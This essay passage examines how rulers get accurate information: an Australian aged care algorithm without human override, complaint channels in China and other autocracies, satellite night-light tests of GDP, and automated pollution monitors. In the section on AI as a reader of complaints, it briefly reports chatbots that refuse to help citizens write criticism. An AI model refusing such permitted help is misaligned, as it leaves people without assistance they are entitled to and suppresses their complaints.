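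The assessor enters the answers in a fixed form that the program can read, and adds one or more of 11 standard clinical tests if the applicant's condition calls for it. According to papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law, the program first assesses what the person can do unaided, then how well their existing help meets their needs. It then checks for "compounding factors", which make a case more complex than others that are similar in the first two respects. The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two steps but not the regression equations used in the third. These formulas give each answer a weight estimated from past data.

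The result is a classification, such as level 5 of the eight funding levels in the Support at Home programme. A separate algorithm assigns a priority category, which affects how long the person waits. Assessors can also write free-text notes, which they use to draw up a support plan, but the notes do not affect the funding level or the priority.

A second official, the assessment delegate, then signs the decision. When Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for, Julia Atkinson, a department official, answered that the delegate makes sure the assessor has filled in the tool properly and that the record describes the person accurately. The delegate therefore checks the program's inputs but has to accept its result.

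Suppose a man with motor neurone disease, which gradually paralyses the body, can still walk and dress himself when the assessor visits. She records this and writes in her notes that he will probably need a wheelchair within months. If no coded question covers how fast he is getting worse, the program will rank him with people whose condition is stable. The delegate correctly confirms that the record is accurate and signs. In June 2026 the government created a priority pathway for people with this disease. The tool had repeatedly underrated how urgent their cases were, according to Liao in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*.

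### How the override disappeared

Assessors could overrule the program in an early trial. The department began building prototypes in 2020, and in 2022 Flinders University oversaw a small test in which actors played older people. In 2023 assessors used the tool in 22,002 real assessments over three months. Officials told the Senate inquiry that the government had decided to remove the override in the run-up to the 2024–25 budget.

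Taylor Fry, a consultancy that reviewed the 2023 data for the department, mainly considered whether the data were good enough for a system that worked alongside human funding decisions. It thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it determine anyone's funding. Its brief did not cover whether the system could replace the human decision-maker.

Assessors had already been using the IAT since 1 July 2024, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *About aged care assessments*. The department says more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 helped it adjust the algorithm. But the rule making the IAT's result binding was new, and assessors had little time to get used to it. Liao reports that early guidance had promised them an override. On the eve of the launch, the department published a revised manual and prepared a script for phoning the assessment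 organisations, explaining that they had to accept the program's result for ongoing home support.

The software still has the override function. Assessors may use it to recommend residential care or a short-term programme, such as end-of-life care, but under the manual they may not move someone from level 3 to level 4. They must enter a reason for each override. The department told the organisations that it would monitor how often their staff overrode results as part of managing their contracts.

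### The case for one rule

Greg Pugh, a senior official in the department, told the inquiry that under the old system people with similar clinical needs received "vastly different outcomes" depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25 assessors placed 20 to 25 per cent of approved home care packages at level four, then the highest level, but the share reached 60 per cent in some jurisdictions. Pugh also said some people had received more funding than they needed, and pointed to A$4 billion in unspent package funds. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, said some people had waited ten months just for an assessment (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National*, 2026).

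The difference between jurisdictions is stronger evidence than the unspent money. Some places have older or sicker populations, but that is unlikely to explain a share more than twice the national one. People also leave funds unspent when they can't find anyone to provide the care. In the financial year that included the first eight months of the new system, the government underspent by A$1.4 billion, and Rae blamed providers' limited capacity, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

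An override would bring back some of the old variation between assessors. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help at the end of June 2026. While funding is limited, an assessor who readily moves clients up makes other assessors' clients wait longer. But a uniform rule is fair only if the coded answers cover everything that matters. If they leave something out, the program will make the same mistake for everyone affected, whereas some assessors would have noticed under the old system.

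### Why the reviews give no error rate

An applicant who disagrees with a decision has 28 days to ask the department in writing to review it. At the Senate hearing, Pugh said that about 800 people had done so since 1 November 2025. The department had completed 181 of these reviews and changed the decision in 24, or 13 per cent.

Later figures from Liao show 989 review requests, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. By early June the department had finalised 606. It affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, while applicants withdrew 215 requests and 102 had no legal standing. The outcome of the other 65 is unclear. Of the 425 reviews finalised between the two counts, 108 (25 per cent) led to a change, so the first 181 were a poor guide to the rest.

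The share of decisions that were wrong seems to depend on what one divides by:

| The 132 changed decisions as a share of | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that affirmed or changed a decision | 224 | 59% |
| All finalised reviews | 606 | 22% |
| Assessments in seven months, at the 2024–25 rate | about 117,000 | 0.1% |

These figures don't measure the tool's error rate. People ask for a review only if they suspect a mistake and are well enough to write in time, or have a relative who can. Anyone who got too much support from the tool has no reason to complain. Pugh's total covered all decisions by assessment organisations, so some requests may not concern the algorithm. A decision may also have changed because of new information about the applicant.

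Reviewers may be unable to correct the most important errors. If they have to apply the same Rules as the program, they can fix a wrong answer in the record, but they must uphold a decision that follows correctly from a bad rule. The rise in review requests could mean that decisions have become worse, but it could also have happened because assessors can no longer settle disagreements themselves and the tool has had a lot of bad publicity. Estimating the error rate would require independent clinicians to reassess a random sample of applicants without knowing the tool's result.

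### The Ombudsman's report

In April 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, announced an investigation. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported it and called for human oversight. Anderson's report, published on 26 October, found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports his view that the department had failed to understand important parts of the law it had created, and perhaps still did not understand them. That would explain why, the day before the launch, the department was still telling assessors what they could override.

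He also called the IAT a "technological black box" because the public could not find out how an applicant's answers produced a result, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that the algorithm was not a black box and that independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions are reasonable, because anyone who has a regression equation can work through it by hand, but the equations were not in the Rules. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, but Anderson said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce results. He found that the department had not complied with the Robodebt Royal Commission's two recommendations on automated decisions.

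The department had relied on the 2023 trial to defend the tool, but Anderson found that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of it and earlier legislation. The department also did not enforce the quality requirements in assessment organisations' contracts or check that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which summarises a report in *The Guardian*. These failures matter more when nobody can change the result, because an unqualified assessor's wrong answer goes directly into the calculation.

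Social Mag (2026) reports that Anderson also criticised the department for making too little use of complaints to find faults. His office had already argued in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Public Statement Aged Care Star Ratings October 2024* (2024) that patterns in complaints can show an agency where its policies and practices need to improve. One family complained that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of 10 to 11 months. A single complaint like this could be a mistake in one file, but several about similar diseases would suggest that the priority rule itself was wrong.

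The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, or how often they were wrong. Anderson stated this limit plainly in his report and called for an independent clinical evaluation, unlike his predecessor in the 2017 report on Robodebt. Neither the department nor its critics can therefore use Anderson's report to settle how well the tool works.

### The government's response

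One of Anderson's ten recommendations was to change the law so that assessment delegates could substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing only "noted" this and pointed to its escalation process for complex cases. Rae had said in a July interview, whose transcript the department published, that an assessment organisation can refer a case to the System Governor, who heads the department, if it thinks the tool has not properly catered for someone's needs. Anderson doubted that this was enough. Escalation takes the power to correct a result away from the person who met the applicant, and organisations will probably save it for the worst cases if it proves slow or laborious.

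The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of the classification and priority mechanisms and plans to publish it in the first half of 2027. Rae and the health minister, Mark Butler, acknowledged that the system "isn't always getting it right".

Opposition senator Anne Ruston introduced a bill to restore the override. According to HelloCare (2026), it would also require notices to explain how the tool was used and let anyone assessed since November 2025 seek a new assessment. A campaign petition from late October, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, claims that the Senate has passed such a bill and that the government is blocking it. In November a Senate committee recommended changing the law immediately to allow human override, so the restriction was evidently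 still in force.

### What overrides reveal about a rule

An override corrects one person's result, and a record of all overrides can also show where the rule goes wrong. Suppose assessors complete 200,000 assessments a year, including 2,000 for people with fast-moving neurological diseases. They override the program in 40 per cent of those cases and 2 per cent of the rest, or 800 and 3,960 cases respectively. The overall rate is 2.4 per cent, which seems acceptable, but a breakdown by diagnosis would show the problem.

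The same records could show whether assessors are at fault. If one organisation overrides 15 per cent of results and others with similar clients override 2 per cent, its staff may be too generous. The direction of the changes is also useful, because assessors can report that a level is too high, which applicants have little reason to do. Assessors can also report errors when an applicant is too ill or confused to ask for a review.

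Counting overrides still measures only disagreement, and assessors can be wrong. They may also stop disagreeing if they come to trust the program too much. An agency could find out who is right by sending a random sample of cases, including some that nobody overrode, to a second clinician who sees neither result. In the 2023 trial, the test for depression in older people and the two incontinence tests were each taken by fewer than 3 per cent of participants, or fewer than about 660 people. The algorithm's designers had little evidence about such cases, so the agency could start by checking more of them.

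The department could collect most of this information and keep decisions uniform by asking each assessor to record the level they would have chosen, while still applying the level the program chose. Instead, it monitors overrides mainly to find assessors who are not following the guidance. At the Senate hearing, its officials could not say how many times delegates had challenged the algorithm's result.

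Removing the override may also spoil the data the department already has. Liao writes that under the escalation arrangements, assessors can change the system's inputs, but the algorithm still determines the result. An assessor who is sure that a client needs more help could record that the client cannot wash herself when she can, with difficulty. The client would get a better package, much as some Chinese villagers got grain in 1959 because provincial officials had misreported their stocks. Nobody has shown that assessors do this. If they did, the files would describe people as more disabled than they are, and the program would appear to be placing them correctly.

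## Petitions and complaint portals under authoritarian rule

An Australian who thinks the aged care program has misjudged her can ask for a review. If that fails, she can go to a newspaper or vote against the government. People under a dictatorship can rarely do either effectively, yet many dictatorships invite them to complain. Pan and Chen (2018), in *Concealing Corruption*, mention official complaint websites in China, Egypt, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam.

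### Why autocrats invite complaints

A ruler needs to know what his local officials are doing, but they can bribe or befriend the inspectors he sends. Residents whom an official has cheated have much less reason to protect him. The ruler can learn of misconduct from their complaints without allowing a free press or contested elections, because a letter to a government office reaches only that office. In East Germany, the law treated readers' letters to newspapers as petitions, which editors had to answer promptly or pass to the authorities. The state therefore learned of many grievances that other readers never saw.

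Complaints can also get round some preference falsification. A woman who would never criticise the party in public may still write to ask why her flat has no heating. But such letters show only part of what a ruler wants to know. Under Leonid Brezhnev, from 1964 to 1982, the Soviet leadership relied on three main sources of information. The KGB, the secret police, tracked dissent, opinion polls measured general satisfaction, and complaint letters showed in detail what people wanted the state to provide. *The Case of the Soviet Union During the Brezhnev Era*, a study of Soviet archives, concludes that none of these was enough on its own.

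### The path of a complaint in China

China's traditional channel is the petition system, *xinfang*, which means "letters and visits". Petitioners who get no answer often try the next level of government up, and some travel to Beijing. Newer channels work by telephone or online:

| Channel | Who receives the complaint | Who answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Petition (*xinfang*) | The letters and visits office at that level of government | The agency or lower government responsible for the matter |
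| 12345 hotline | A city call centre | The department or neighbourhood office responsible |
| Mayor's mailbox | A general office of the city government | The relevant bureau, hardly ever the mayor |
| County web forum | An information office that reports to the head of the county government | That office, or an agency to which it forwards the complaint |
| 12369 pollution line | The local environmental bureau, though every level of government can see the complaint | The same bureau, which must investigate |

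In every row, the office that answers may be the one that caused the problem.

Officials have some incentive to deal with complaints well. Counties judge their information offices and the agencies that receive forwarded complaints on how fully and quickly they respond. Since 2019 Beijing has ranked its neighbourhood offices on how many 12345 callers they contact, how many problems they solve and how satisfied the callers are. An office can raise its ranking by solving problems, but also by talking callers into giving a good rating.

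Petitions count for little in the promotion of more senior officials. Pan and Chen examined several provinces' promotion criteria. Out of 350 points, economic development is worth 100 and social stability 75, and managing petitions accounts for five of those 75. But an official who fails to prevent protests or root out corruption can lose his chance of promotion however well he does elsewhere. He therefore risks little by handling petitions badly, provided that nobody protests and his superiors hear nothing about corruption.

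### What gets an answer

Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, tested what makes county officials reply. They posted a request on the web forums of 2,103 Chinese counties from an invented unemployed man, who asked for help getting a minimum income benefit that his residential committee had refused him. In three randomly chosen groups of counties, they added a sentence to the request. One version hinted that he and others in the same position might act together, another threatened to report the problem to higher officials, and a third said that he was a loyal, long-standing party member.

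| Added sentence | Counties that replied | Counties that replied where anyone could see it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 21% |
| Hint of joint action | 42% | 32% |
| Threat to tell higher officials | 40% | 26% |
| Party loyalty | 36% | 25% |

Threatening joint action and threatening to report officials to their superiors each raised the reply rate by more than chance would explain, but claiming party loyalty did not. The hint of joint action also clearly increased public replies. Chen and colleagues suggest that when several people share a grievance, giving one public answer takes less work than finding each of them. An official threatened with a report to his superiors would rather settle the matter quietly.

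Even when threatened, more than half of the counties did not reply within 20 working days. The experiment measured only replies, because there was no real family whose benefit a county could approve.

In a similar test for *Constituency Service under Nondemocratic Rule* (2017), Distelhorst and Hou sent 1,225 letters to mayors' mailboxes in 2012 and 2013. The letters came from invented job seekers, migrant workers, graduates and business owners, asking about benefits, wages, taxes or starting a business. Forty-three per cent received a helpful answer. In comparable studies, members of the US Congress and state legislators answered between 19 and 57 per cent of letters.

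In a later experiment, researchers asked mayors' offices in more than 6,000 cities how to start a business. Chinese and German cities answered 36 to 37 per cent of requests and American cities 22 per cent, according to the abstract posted in Marginal Revolution's *Street-Level Responsiveness of City Governments in China, Germany, and the United States* (2021). These comparisons favour China a little, because a Chinese prefecture has far more staff than an American legislator. Still, an authoritarian government can answer routine questions about as well as a democratic one.

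Helpful answers were more common in places with more labour protests and less farming. Local government revenue made no difference once Distelhorst and Hou had controlled for these. They argue that people in industrial cities depend more on public services and so have more to ask for, which means the government learns more by encouraging them to keep writing. Officials who have seen strikes may also be more nervous about every letter, and a correlation cannot separate the two explanations.

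Officials can reply to complaints more attentively without solving them any better. *Responsiveness in Flux*, a 2026 conference paper on 670,000 posts between Chinese citizens and officials, found that when a mayor's promotion was at stake, officials offered more symbolic gestures but no better solutions. Lueders's *Electoral Responsiveness in Closed Autocracies* found that the East German government answered petitions up to 31 per cent faster before elections, even though these were uncontested. Petitions in East Germany sometimes also brought practical help, as after 1971 the state built more housing in regions that had petitioned more.

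### Complaints that never reached the province

In December 2014 someone leaked the emails of the party's propaganda department in a south central Chinese prefecture that Pan and Chen call J Prefecture. The department's job included collecting online complaints that were angering the public and reporting them to the province. The archive contained 643 monitoring reports covering 3,423 complaints. Some reports went to the province and others stayed within the prefecture, so Pan and Chen could see what the department had held back.

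The department was less likely to pass on complaints accusing the prefecture government of embezzlement, graft or violence than complaints about matters such as schools or pollution. It also tended to hold back accusations against counties below the prefecture that had workplace or birthplace ties to the prefecture's leaders, and was more likely to pass on accusations against counties without such ties.

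The department may have left out these accusations because the prefecture's leaders, not the provincial propaganda department, decide whether its head gets promoted. According to Stanford News (2018), Pan and Chen considered the innocent explanation that the department left out accusations it thought unreliable or trivial. That explanation fits the pattern less well, because an accusation is no less credible when the accused comes from the same town as the prefecture's leaders.

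The department sent genuine complaints to the province and left out the dangerous ones, so it rarely had to lie. Omissions are harder to detect and punish than invented figures. Most of the missing complaints stayed online, however, because the prefecture could delete posts only from websites it managed. This evidence comes from one prefecture, and nobody knows how typical it was.

### When the state already had the data

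Automatic monitors at 24,620 Chinese industrial plants record emissions every hour and publish them. These plants produce more than three quarters of the country's industrial emissions. Regulators therefore had nearly everything they needed to catch polluters, but in 2019 more than a third of the plants broke emissions limits at least once.

*Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) tested whether complaints make a difference. The researchers randomly assigned plants to three groups. For eight months of 2020, when a plant in the first group broke a pollution limit, volunteers complained privately to the regulator or the firm. When a plant in the second group broke one, they posted about it on Weibo and tagged the local environmental bureau. They did not complain about plants in the third group.

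Private complaints cut violations by about 25 per cent compared with plants that received none. Public complaints with almost the same wording cut them by more than 60 per cent and lowered the sulphur dioxide concentration in those plants' emissions by 12.2 per cent. In the experiment, a paid firm also added about ten likes and shares to half of the public posts, which made the bureau 40 per cent more likely to reply and nearly 65 per cent more likely to inspect the plant. Plants that nobody complained about did not pollute more, so the gains did not come from moving inspectors away from them.

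The complaints contained no new facts about pollution, but they showed that someone objected to it. Regulators told the researchers that local politicians informally asked them to go easy on economically important firms, but that a protest could end an official's career. In such a case, better detection would have achieved little, because the bureau lacked a reason to act until people complained publicly.

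### How to read a complaint count

A ruler may be pleased to hear that complaints have halved. Distelhorst and Hou's model of why people write helps to show when he should be. Someone complains if the help she expects is worth more than the trouble of writing. Under a repressive government, she also has to consider the risk of punishment. She therefore writes if

*p* × *b* > *c* + *r* × *h*

where *p* is the chance that the government helps, *b* is what the help is worth to her, *c* is the cost of writing, *r* is the chance of punishment and *h* is the harm it would do her.

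Suppose a pensioner values a working radiator at 1,000 yuan and the time and effort of writing a letter at 50 yuan. If her radiator works, she has no reason to write. If it is broken, she feels safe and she thinks a letter has a 10 per cent chance of getting it repaired, the expected benefit is 100 yuan and she writes. If her neighbours' letters go unanswered and she lowers the chance to 4 per cent, the expected benefit falls to 40 yuan and she does not write. If she still believes in the 10 per cent but sees a 1 per cent risk of a punishment she would pay 10,000 yuan to avoid, the expected cost rises to 150 yuan and she again does not write.

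The city sees the same thing in each case:

| What happened | Cold flats | Share of residents who write | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 |
| The city repaired half the flats | 5,000 | 20% | 1,000 |
| Police questioned people who wrote | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 |
| Nobody answered last year's letters | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 |
| More boilers failed and more people gave up | 20,000 | 5% | 1,000 |

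The political scientist Martin Dimitrov has studied this problem in communist Bulgaria, where the party treated letters as a "barometer of public opinion" (Dimitrov, *What the Party Wanted to Know*). He links complaining to trust, because people take their problems to a government they think might solve them. On this view, the decline in complaints in the last years before the party lost power in 1989 was a bad sign for it, because many Bulgarians had stopped expecting it to help.

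Officials can also suppress complaints to lower the count. Until 2013, the Chinese central government ranked provinces by how many of their petitioners came to Beijing outside the official procedure. Local governments responded by sending people to intercept petitioners on the way, which improved their ranking but kept those petitioners' complaints from reaching the central government.

The city could find out which row of the table it is in by measuring the temperature in 500 randomly chosen flats. The letters themselves give weaker evidence. Fear should reduce accusations against officials more than complaints about potholes, while despair should reduce letters most where the replies have been worst. Distelhorst and Hou read 100 real letters that ten prefectures had published and found that only 4 per cent reported corruption. But officials had probably screened the letters, so the figure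 cannot show how many accusations people sent.

A rising number of complaints is just as ambiguous, because it may mean that services have become worse, or that more people trust the channel or have learned it exists. A ruler who punishes officials for every increase will lead them to make complaining difficult.

The formula covers only the person complaining, who must believe that complaining is safe and may help. The J Prefecture case adds that the person reading the complaint must not be the accused or depend on the accused for promotion. The pollution experiment adds that someone with power over the problem must have a reason to use it. If a channel fails any of these conditions, the ruler will learn less from it than the number of complaints suggests.

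### AI as the reader of complaints

Some local governments in China have begun to use AI to handle complaints. In February 2025 Futian, a district of Shenzhen, introduced "digital employees" built on a DeepSeek model, whose tasks included sending residents' complaints to the right department. The district publicised gains in speed and accuracy, but there is little independent evidence that such systems solve more of the problems people report, which is harder to measure.

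An AI system would help by reading complaints much faster than people can. Pan and Chen cite an estimate that a person would need 2,080 hours, or a year of full-time work, to find the strikes mentioned in three years of related Weibo posts. The system could also find clusters in the complaints, as it could in the benefit office's refusals, and show that most of the letters about cold flats came from buildings served by one boiler plant.

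AI could also bypass the accused office. The complaints that J Prefecture's propaganda department omitted were still on public websites. A system run by the province could have collected them, and the omissions would have mattered much less. This would help the province oversee the prefecture, but it would do nothing about accusations against provincial leaders, who would control the system. The same problem recurs at each higher level, until complaints about the ruler's own policy go to the ruler.

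In a state run by AI, many complaints would be about decisions an AI system had made, and a copy of that system would be a poor judge of them, as with the benefit office's appeals. Chatbots that refuse to help with criticism, as some did in Liu and colleagues' tests, would also reduce the number of complaints recorded.

Even a reliable AI clerk would change why complaints get answers. County officials replied more often when the unemployed man hinted at protest or threatened to tell their superiors, because they had careers to lose. An AI clerk would have no career to protect, so it could answer every letter, with or without a threat, rather than 32 per cent of them. Whether a reply led to any action would depend on the instructions and money the ruler had given the clerk.

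AI also makes complaints easier to write. This lowers *c* in the formula, so people who find official letters difficult will send more of them, but so will people with a grudge. Chen and colleagues invented their unemployed man, and the replies they quote treat him as a genuine applicant. Someone who wanted to ruin an honest official could invent a hundred victims as easily as one, and a system that looks for clusters of complaints would detect them.

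Checking such accusations often requires a visit. One farmer in Distelhorst and Hou's sample wrote that his village had offered him only 500 yuan for fields it wanted for a reservoir. Another letter said that a mine had gathered more than fifty thugs to threaten people in a dispute, and that the police had not arrived an hour after being called. The village and the police would have written any records of these events, so checking the letters against those records would favour the accused. An investigator could look at the fields, talk to the neighbours separately and notice who seemed afraid to answer.

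In China, the local bureau must confirm a pollution violation on site before it can punish a firm, even if a monitor has recorded it, because monitors can malfunction and readings can jump when a plant starts up. Buntaine and colleagues accompanied inspectors on several of these visits and learned that almost all the large plants already owned the equipment they needed to meet the limits, but sometimes switched it off to save on running costs. Neither the emissions data nor a complaint from someone outside the plant could have shown this. This matters for the remedy, because a loan for new filters would not stop a firm from turning off the ones it has.

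## Satellites, sensors and other checks on official figures

Visits to factories and villages take time, so a government can make only a few. Automatic instruments can measure conditions every day, in thousands of places, without relying on what anyone chooses to report. Economists have used American weather satellites, for example, to test whether governments exaggerate their economic growth.

### What night lights show

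*Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, 2012) estimates growth from city lights recorded by satellites that the US Air Force designed to find clouds by moonlight. Each satellite observes every place on Earth between 8:30 and 10 pm local time. American government scientists discard nights with cloud, bright moonlight, northern lights or forest fires and average the rest, about 39 nights a year. They give each square of land, a little under a kilometre across, a brightness from 0 to 63.

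People use more light as they get richer, because almost everything they do in the evening requires it. Henderson and colleagues compared light with gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what a country produces) in 188 countries from 1992 to 2008. After removing fixed differences between countries and anything that affected all countries in the same year, such as a new satellite, they estimated that 1 per cent more light goes with 0.277 per cent more GDP. The standard error is 0.031, so the true figure probably lies between about 0.22 and 0.34.

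After adjustment for country and year, light explains only about 21 per cent of the remaining variation in GDP, far too little to show that a government lied about a particular year. But combining light with official figures can still give a better estimate if their errors are unrelated. For countries with the weakest statistics, Henderson and colleagues recommend giving reported growth and the growth predicted from light roughly equal weight. If such a country reports growth of 6 per cent and the growth predicted from light is 2 per cent, the best estimate is about 4 per cent. Henderson and colleagues' estimates differ from the official ones by up to three percentage points a year.

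### Testing whether autocracies exaggerate

A government with poor statistics may err in either direction, whereas a dishonest one will usually err upwards. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, looked for this difference in 184 countries between 1992 and 2013, using Freedom House's ratings of political freedom. In simplified form, his regression is

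ln(GDP) = *a* + *b* ln(light) + *c* (autocracy) + *d* (ln(light) × autocracy)

where *a* varies by country and by year. If *d* is zero, the same increase in light goes with the same increase in reported GDP under any kind of government. Martinez found that *d* is positive. If light grows by 10 per cent in two countries, a democracy will typically report about 3 per cent growth and an autocracy about 4.

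Satellites record light in the same way whoever governs, but governments produce their own GDP figures. Martinez therefore attributes it to exaggeration when autocracies report more growth than democracies for the same increase in night-time light. He estimates that autocracies overstate growth by about 35 per cent, so one that reports 5 per cent a year has probably grown by 3.7 per cent (5 divided by 1.35). After 20 years at these rates, its economy would be 2.65 times its original size in the official figures but 2.07 times in reality.

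This reasoning assumes that real growth produces as much extra light in an autocracy as in a democracy. The assumption could fail if autocracies grow mainly through mines or heavy industry, which may add more to GDP than to light. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2018), an earlier draft, reports that economic structure, statistical capacity, urbanisation and electrification do not explain the gap. The timing is more persuasive, because the gap widens in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country becomes too rich to qualify for foreign aid and so no longer gains by looking poor. There is no reason to expect a country's mix of mines and factories to change just before an election.

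*Reconsidering Regime Type and Growth*, an earlier study by Magee and Doces, found that dictatorships overstate growth by 0.5 to 1.5 points a year. This fits Martinez's estimate, which implies an overstatement of about one point when true growth is 3 per cent. But both studies rely on night lights, so any flaw in that measure affects both. The 35 per cent is also an average, so applying it to every autocracy would penalise those that report honestly, as a uniform discount on the 1958 harvest claims would have penalised Jilin.

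### Objections to the evidence from lights

The brightness scale stops at 63, so a city centre that has reached that value cannot get any brighter in the data. Only 0.1 per cent of squares are at the limit, but they are mostly in rich, crowded places, and *Top lights* (2022) proposes a correction because ordinary images miss the true brightness of large cities. When recorded light stops rising but GDP keeps growing, a country that reports its GDP honestly looks as if it is exaggerating. This probably affects rich democracies most, in which case Martinez's estimate is too low, but it could also make an autocracy with a huge, fast-growing capital look dishonest.

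The instruments also changed as the sensors aged and the Air Force adjusted their sensitivity without recording it. Comparing countries within the same year removes much of this problem, because the same satellites observe them all. Chiovelli, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2025) built a series for 1992 to 2023 that corrects for saturation, for glow that spills over the edges of towns and for the switch to a newer generation of satellites. In the poor regions where they tested it, the corrected series predicted local development better than the raw one.

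No correction to night-time light data can recover growth that produces no extra light, such as a farm doubling its crop or a law firm doubling its fees without using more lighting. Statistical offices in poor countries also measure farming and informal work badly, according to *Why Is Growth in Developing Countries So Hard to Measure?* (2021), which suggests using satellite data on crops alongside the official accounts.

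China is the hardest case, and studies of its growth figures disagree. *China's GDP Growth May be Understated* (Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin, 2018) used night-time lights to decide how much weight to give other Chinese indicators, and concluded that growth was higher than reported. *Chinese Economic Growth Doesn't Appear Overstated* (Clark, Dawson and colleagues, 2017), a summary of this work, says that the estimate had never been appreciably below the official rate since 2012. *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* reaches the opposite conclusion from value-added tax records. It puts growth from 2010 to 2016 at 1.8 percentage points a year below the official rate, enough to make the economy about a tenth smaller by 2016. Firms have reason to understate their sales to the tax office, but this doesn't affect the growth rate if they understate them by the same share every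 year.

These results do not refute Martinez, who estimated an average for all autocracies, but they show how little can be said about one country. Estimates for later years also disagree. *Is China Really Growing at 5 Percent?* (Barcelona, Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues, 2025) finds that official growth since 2020 has matched other indicators, such as industrial production and other countries' reported exports to China. Liberty Street Economics (2025), the New York Federal Reserve's blog, suggests that growth was moderately slower than reported between 2021 and 2024. Econbrowser's *Official GDP vs. Alternatives* (2026) quotes a Bank of Finland estimate that growth in 2025 was about one percentage point below the official 5 per cent.

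Barcelona and colleagues take the long-run trend from official GDP, so their indicator would miss an exaggeration that stayed the same every year, but it does detect smoothing. According to the indicator, growth fell by five percentage points between early 2014 and early 2015 and then recovered, while the official rate hardly moved. A smoothed series may be right on average and still hide a slump when there is still time to respond. China's leaders may have had better figures than the public. Li Keqiang, later premier, reportedly told an American diplomat in 2007 that he preferred to watch electricity use, rail freight and bank lending.

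### Monitors that replace the reporting official

Governments can also replace officials' reports with instrument readings. Chinese cities once measured their own air quality and sent the results to higher authorities. From about 2012, the central government installed automatic monitors that transmit their readings directly. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) examines the effect on the reported figures.

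A study published by the American Economic Association used news reports to find the date on which each of 123 cities, with 654 monitoring stations between them, switched to new monitors, and compared readings just before and just after. Installing a monitor does not make the air dirtier, so a sudden jump on that date must come from the measuring or the reporting. Reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, rose by 35 per cent at once and stayed higher. A city that had reported 100 micrograms per cubic metre would now report 135, which means that the old figure had left out about a quarter of the pollution.

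Part of the jump could come from better equipment, but the pattern across cities suggests that officials also hid pollution. In their working paper, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020) report that poorer cities and cities with dirtier air under-reported more. The central government had therefore been most misinformed about the places with the worst air. Residents had been misinformed too, and searches for face masks and air filters rose after the change.

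Automation did not end the cheating. In early 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an used a key they had kept to enter an automatic air-monitoring station. They stuffed cotton gauze into the air intake to catch dust before the instrument could measure it, and deleted the surveillance video. National monitoring staff noticed the odd readings, and a court jailed the officials. Elsewhere, cities have sprayed water near their monitors, which cleans only the air around the instrument.

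An official can also stop measuring. Mu, Rubin and Zou looked for this in the United States by checking whether air monitors shut down on days when the local government had forecast bad air. One monitor in Jersey City, which people suspected had been shut down deliberately during a traffic jam in 2013, took 33 per cent fewer samples on such days. The method requires a record of when the monitor was off and an independent reason to expect bad readings, but not a second monitor.

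These cases suggest that automatic instruments make lying harder and riskier. Before automation, a Chinese official could change a number at his desk, but officials in Xi'an had to break into a building to distort the readings. Someone still has to act on accurate readings, and Chinese regulators left polluting factories alone until people complained in public.

### Wuhan, December 2019

China also tried to bypass local officials in public health. During the SARS epidemic of 2002 and 2003, local officials concealed cases of the new and deadly respiratory disease. The government then built a computer system through which hospitals report infectious diseases directly to the national disease control centre in Beijing. Removing the layers in between should have prevented most of the loss and bias that occur as reports move up.

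In December 2019, doctors in Wuhan began to see patients with unexplained pneumonia, which the system covered. The New York Times reported in March 2020 that hospitals deferred to local health officials, who did not want to send bad news upward and kept the cases out of the system. Beijing learned of the outbreak at the end of December, after someone leaked two internal documents online. Local officials then applied narrow criteria for confirming cases, which favoured patients linked to one seafood market. This hid evidence that the disease was passing from person to person, and for more than a week in January the city announced no new cases.

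The system failed at its first step because a disease report existed only if a person decided to enter it, whereas a pollution monitor samples the air automatically. Doctors did notice the disease, and some raised the alarm, but a report depended on whether the people between them and the reporting system were willing to use it.

An AI system could remove that decision by reading lung scans, laboratory results and admissions directly from hospital computers. It might have connected a group of patients who had similar scans, negative influenza tests and jobs at the same market. It would also raise false alarms, because pneumonia is common in winter. If it checked 10,000 hospitals every day and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, Beijing would have ten false alarms a day to investigate. Local officials could also tell doctors to record the cases as ordinary influenza, and the system would be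 relying on false records.

### Independent statistical offices

A government can learn many facts, such as how many people have jobs, only by asking, because no instrument measures them. The check on those figures is the independence of the people who ask. Stalin's government executed the officials in charge of the 1937 Soviet census, which had counted far fewer people than he had claimed. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, a summary of Martinez's work, cites this as an extreme example of what autocrats can do to statisticians.

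In a much milder case, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported on 1 August 2025 that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it lowered its estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000. President Trump dismissed the bureau's head, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and claimed without evidence that the figures were rigged.
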